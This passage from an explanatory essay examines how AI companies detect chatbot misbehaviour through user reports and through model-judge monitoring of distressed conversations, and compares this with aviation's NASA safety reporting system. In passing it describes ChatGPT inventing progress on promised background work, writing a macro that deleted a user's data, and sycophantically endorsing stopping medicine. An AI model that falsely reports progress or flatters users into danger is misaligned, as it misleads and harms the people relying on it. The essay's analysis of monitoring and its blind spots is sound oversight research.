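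Complaints can surge without an underlying fault. When users said in 2024 that Claude was getting worse, Anthropic found no widespread problem and had not changed the model, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*. Investigating every such complaint for weeks would waste a lot of time, so companies need a quick way to check whether complaints cluster around a version, server or date.

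### Finding problems in users' reactions

OpenAI has developed a way to look for misbehavior without waiting for reports. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company uses reasoning models to review past ChatGPT conversations. The models look for conversations in which the user becomes more upset, frustrated or discouraged, then assess whether something ChatGPT did might be the reason. They quote the evidence, and OpenAI groups similar cases to find patterns.

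ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one such conversation, a user asked about an earthquake they had just felt, and ChatGPT kept insisting on details of a different one. In another, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells, and the user came back to say that all their data was gone.

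A third case closely resembles the false escalations that Brooks and the user in Pennsylvania described. ChatGPT promised to work in the background, gave delivery times and invented progress while the user waited for hours. The judge inferred from the contradictions that the promises were false. A company that searched for this pattern could find people who wrongly believe they have reported a problem.

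The method also detected known differences between models, such as GPT-5's tone being less casual than GPT-4o's. On test conversations labeled by human experts, newer judges were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at estimating severity. Sheahan concludes that even fairly recent models were not capable enough for this work, so the method will probably improve.

Even if violations are twice as likely in conversations where users' moods worsen, judges who search only those conversations will miss many violations. Suppose users' moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. That 10% would contain only about 18% of all violations. The other 82% would be in conversations where the user's mood didn't seem to worsen.

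Sycophancy is especially likely to be in that second group. A user who is delighted to hear that they can stop taking their medicine shows no unhappiness for the judge to detect, just as such a user would have given no thumbs-down in the A/B test. OpenAI does not use this method to train models to improve users' mood, so it avoids repeating its mistake with GPT-4o, but choosing conversations by mood can still miss cases like this. The company could catch more of them by having judges read a random sample as well.

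Other harms never show up in the chat. The woman whose former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her was not in his conversations, and he seemed pleased with the results. In one of Sheahan's examples, the judges caught a possible romance scam only because the user's requests for money sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". OpenAI also limits the search to people whose settings let it use their conversations to improve its models.

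This monitoring therefore adds to reports but can't replace them. A report can include facts from outside the conversation, such as an illness or a missing web page, and the company may not know what to look for without it. Monitoring can then help the company estimate how often the same behavior occurs, which the user doesn't know. If one user reports the medical answer, judges could search a million conversations for similar advice, whatever the users' mood, and repeat the search after a fix to see whether the rate had fallen.

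### A neutral recipient in aviation

People may still hesitate to report a problem to an organization that could punish them or has a reason to play it down. American aviation addressed part of this problem by having a separate agency receive the reports. A 1974 airline crash had shown that people in aviation were not sharing enough information, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide for pilots. The next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can suspend pilots' licenses, set up a voluntary reporting program. It then asked NASA, the space agency, to receive and analyze the reports.

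The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works. Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing sign and taxis onto the wrong runway, without causing an accident. The pilot sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA may call with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. NASA also removes other identifying details from the report and can promptly warn the FAA about the sign.

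The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the pilot's identity or use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the mistake from another source, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, the pilot had no other finding against them in the past five years, and they can prove that they reported the mistake to NASA within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names included.

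Unlike a bounty program, NASA also wants everyone involved in an incident to report it separately. *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Gilbert, 2007) quotes the agency as saying that several reports give "a richer, fuller picture of what happened". A copilot doesn't get a waiver if the captain files on their behalf. An AI company that pays only the first person to report a flaw discourages everyone else from reporting it.

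The evidence that people trust ASRS is fairly good. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management, and Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, puts the total at over 1.5 million reports. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so the incentive clearly works, but this also makes the number of reports a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. None of this shows how many accidents the system has prevented, which is hard to measure because aircraft, training and air traffic control have all changed since the 1970s.

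An AI version of aviation's safety reporting system would suit some reporters better than others. Pilots often report their own mistakes, so the closest equivalent is an engineer who accidentally gave an agent internet access or restarted a test too soon. That engineer may know more than any user but fear for their job. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but no AI regulator licenses engineers, and a regulator's waiver wouldn't stop an employer from firing someone or a victim from suing. Under the EU's code, companies report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the body that enforces the rules.

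Anonymity would also be harder to arrange. The FAA can replace a confusing sign without knowing which pilot misread it, but fixing a chatbot requires knowing which model gave the answer. The recipient would have to remove the user's name but keep the developer's. A long conversation about someone's illness and family may identify them even without a name, and removing those details might also remove the evidence that the advice was dangerous.

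The recipient would need to pass what it learned to someone able to act on it. NASA can't order an airport to change a sign, but it can tell the FAA, which has authority over aviation. Few AI regulators have comparable power over a model's everyday behavior. The recipient could still publish patterns that no single company would see, such as several firms' agents damaging websites in the same way, and ask developers to check their own records. But for a stalking victim who needs an account suspended that day, it would only add a step before the report reached the people who can help.
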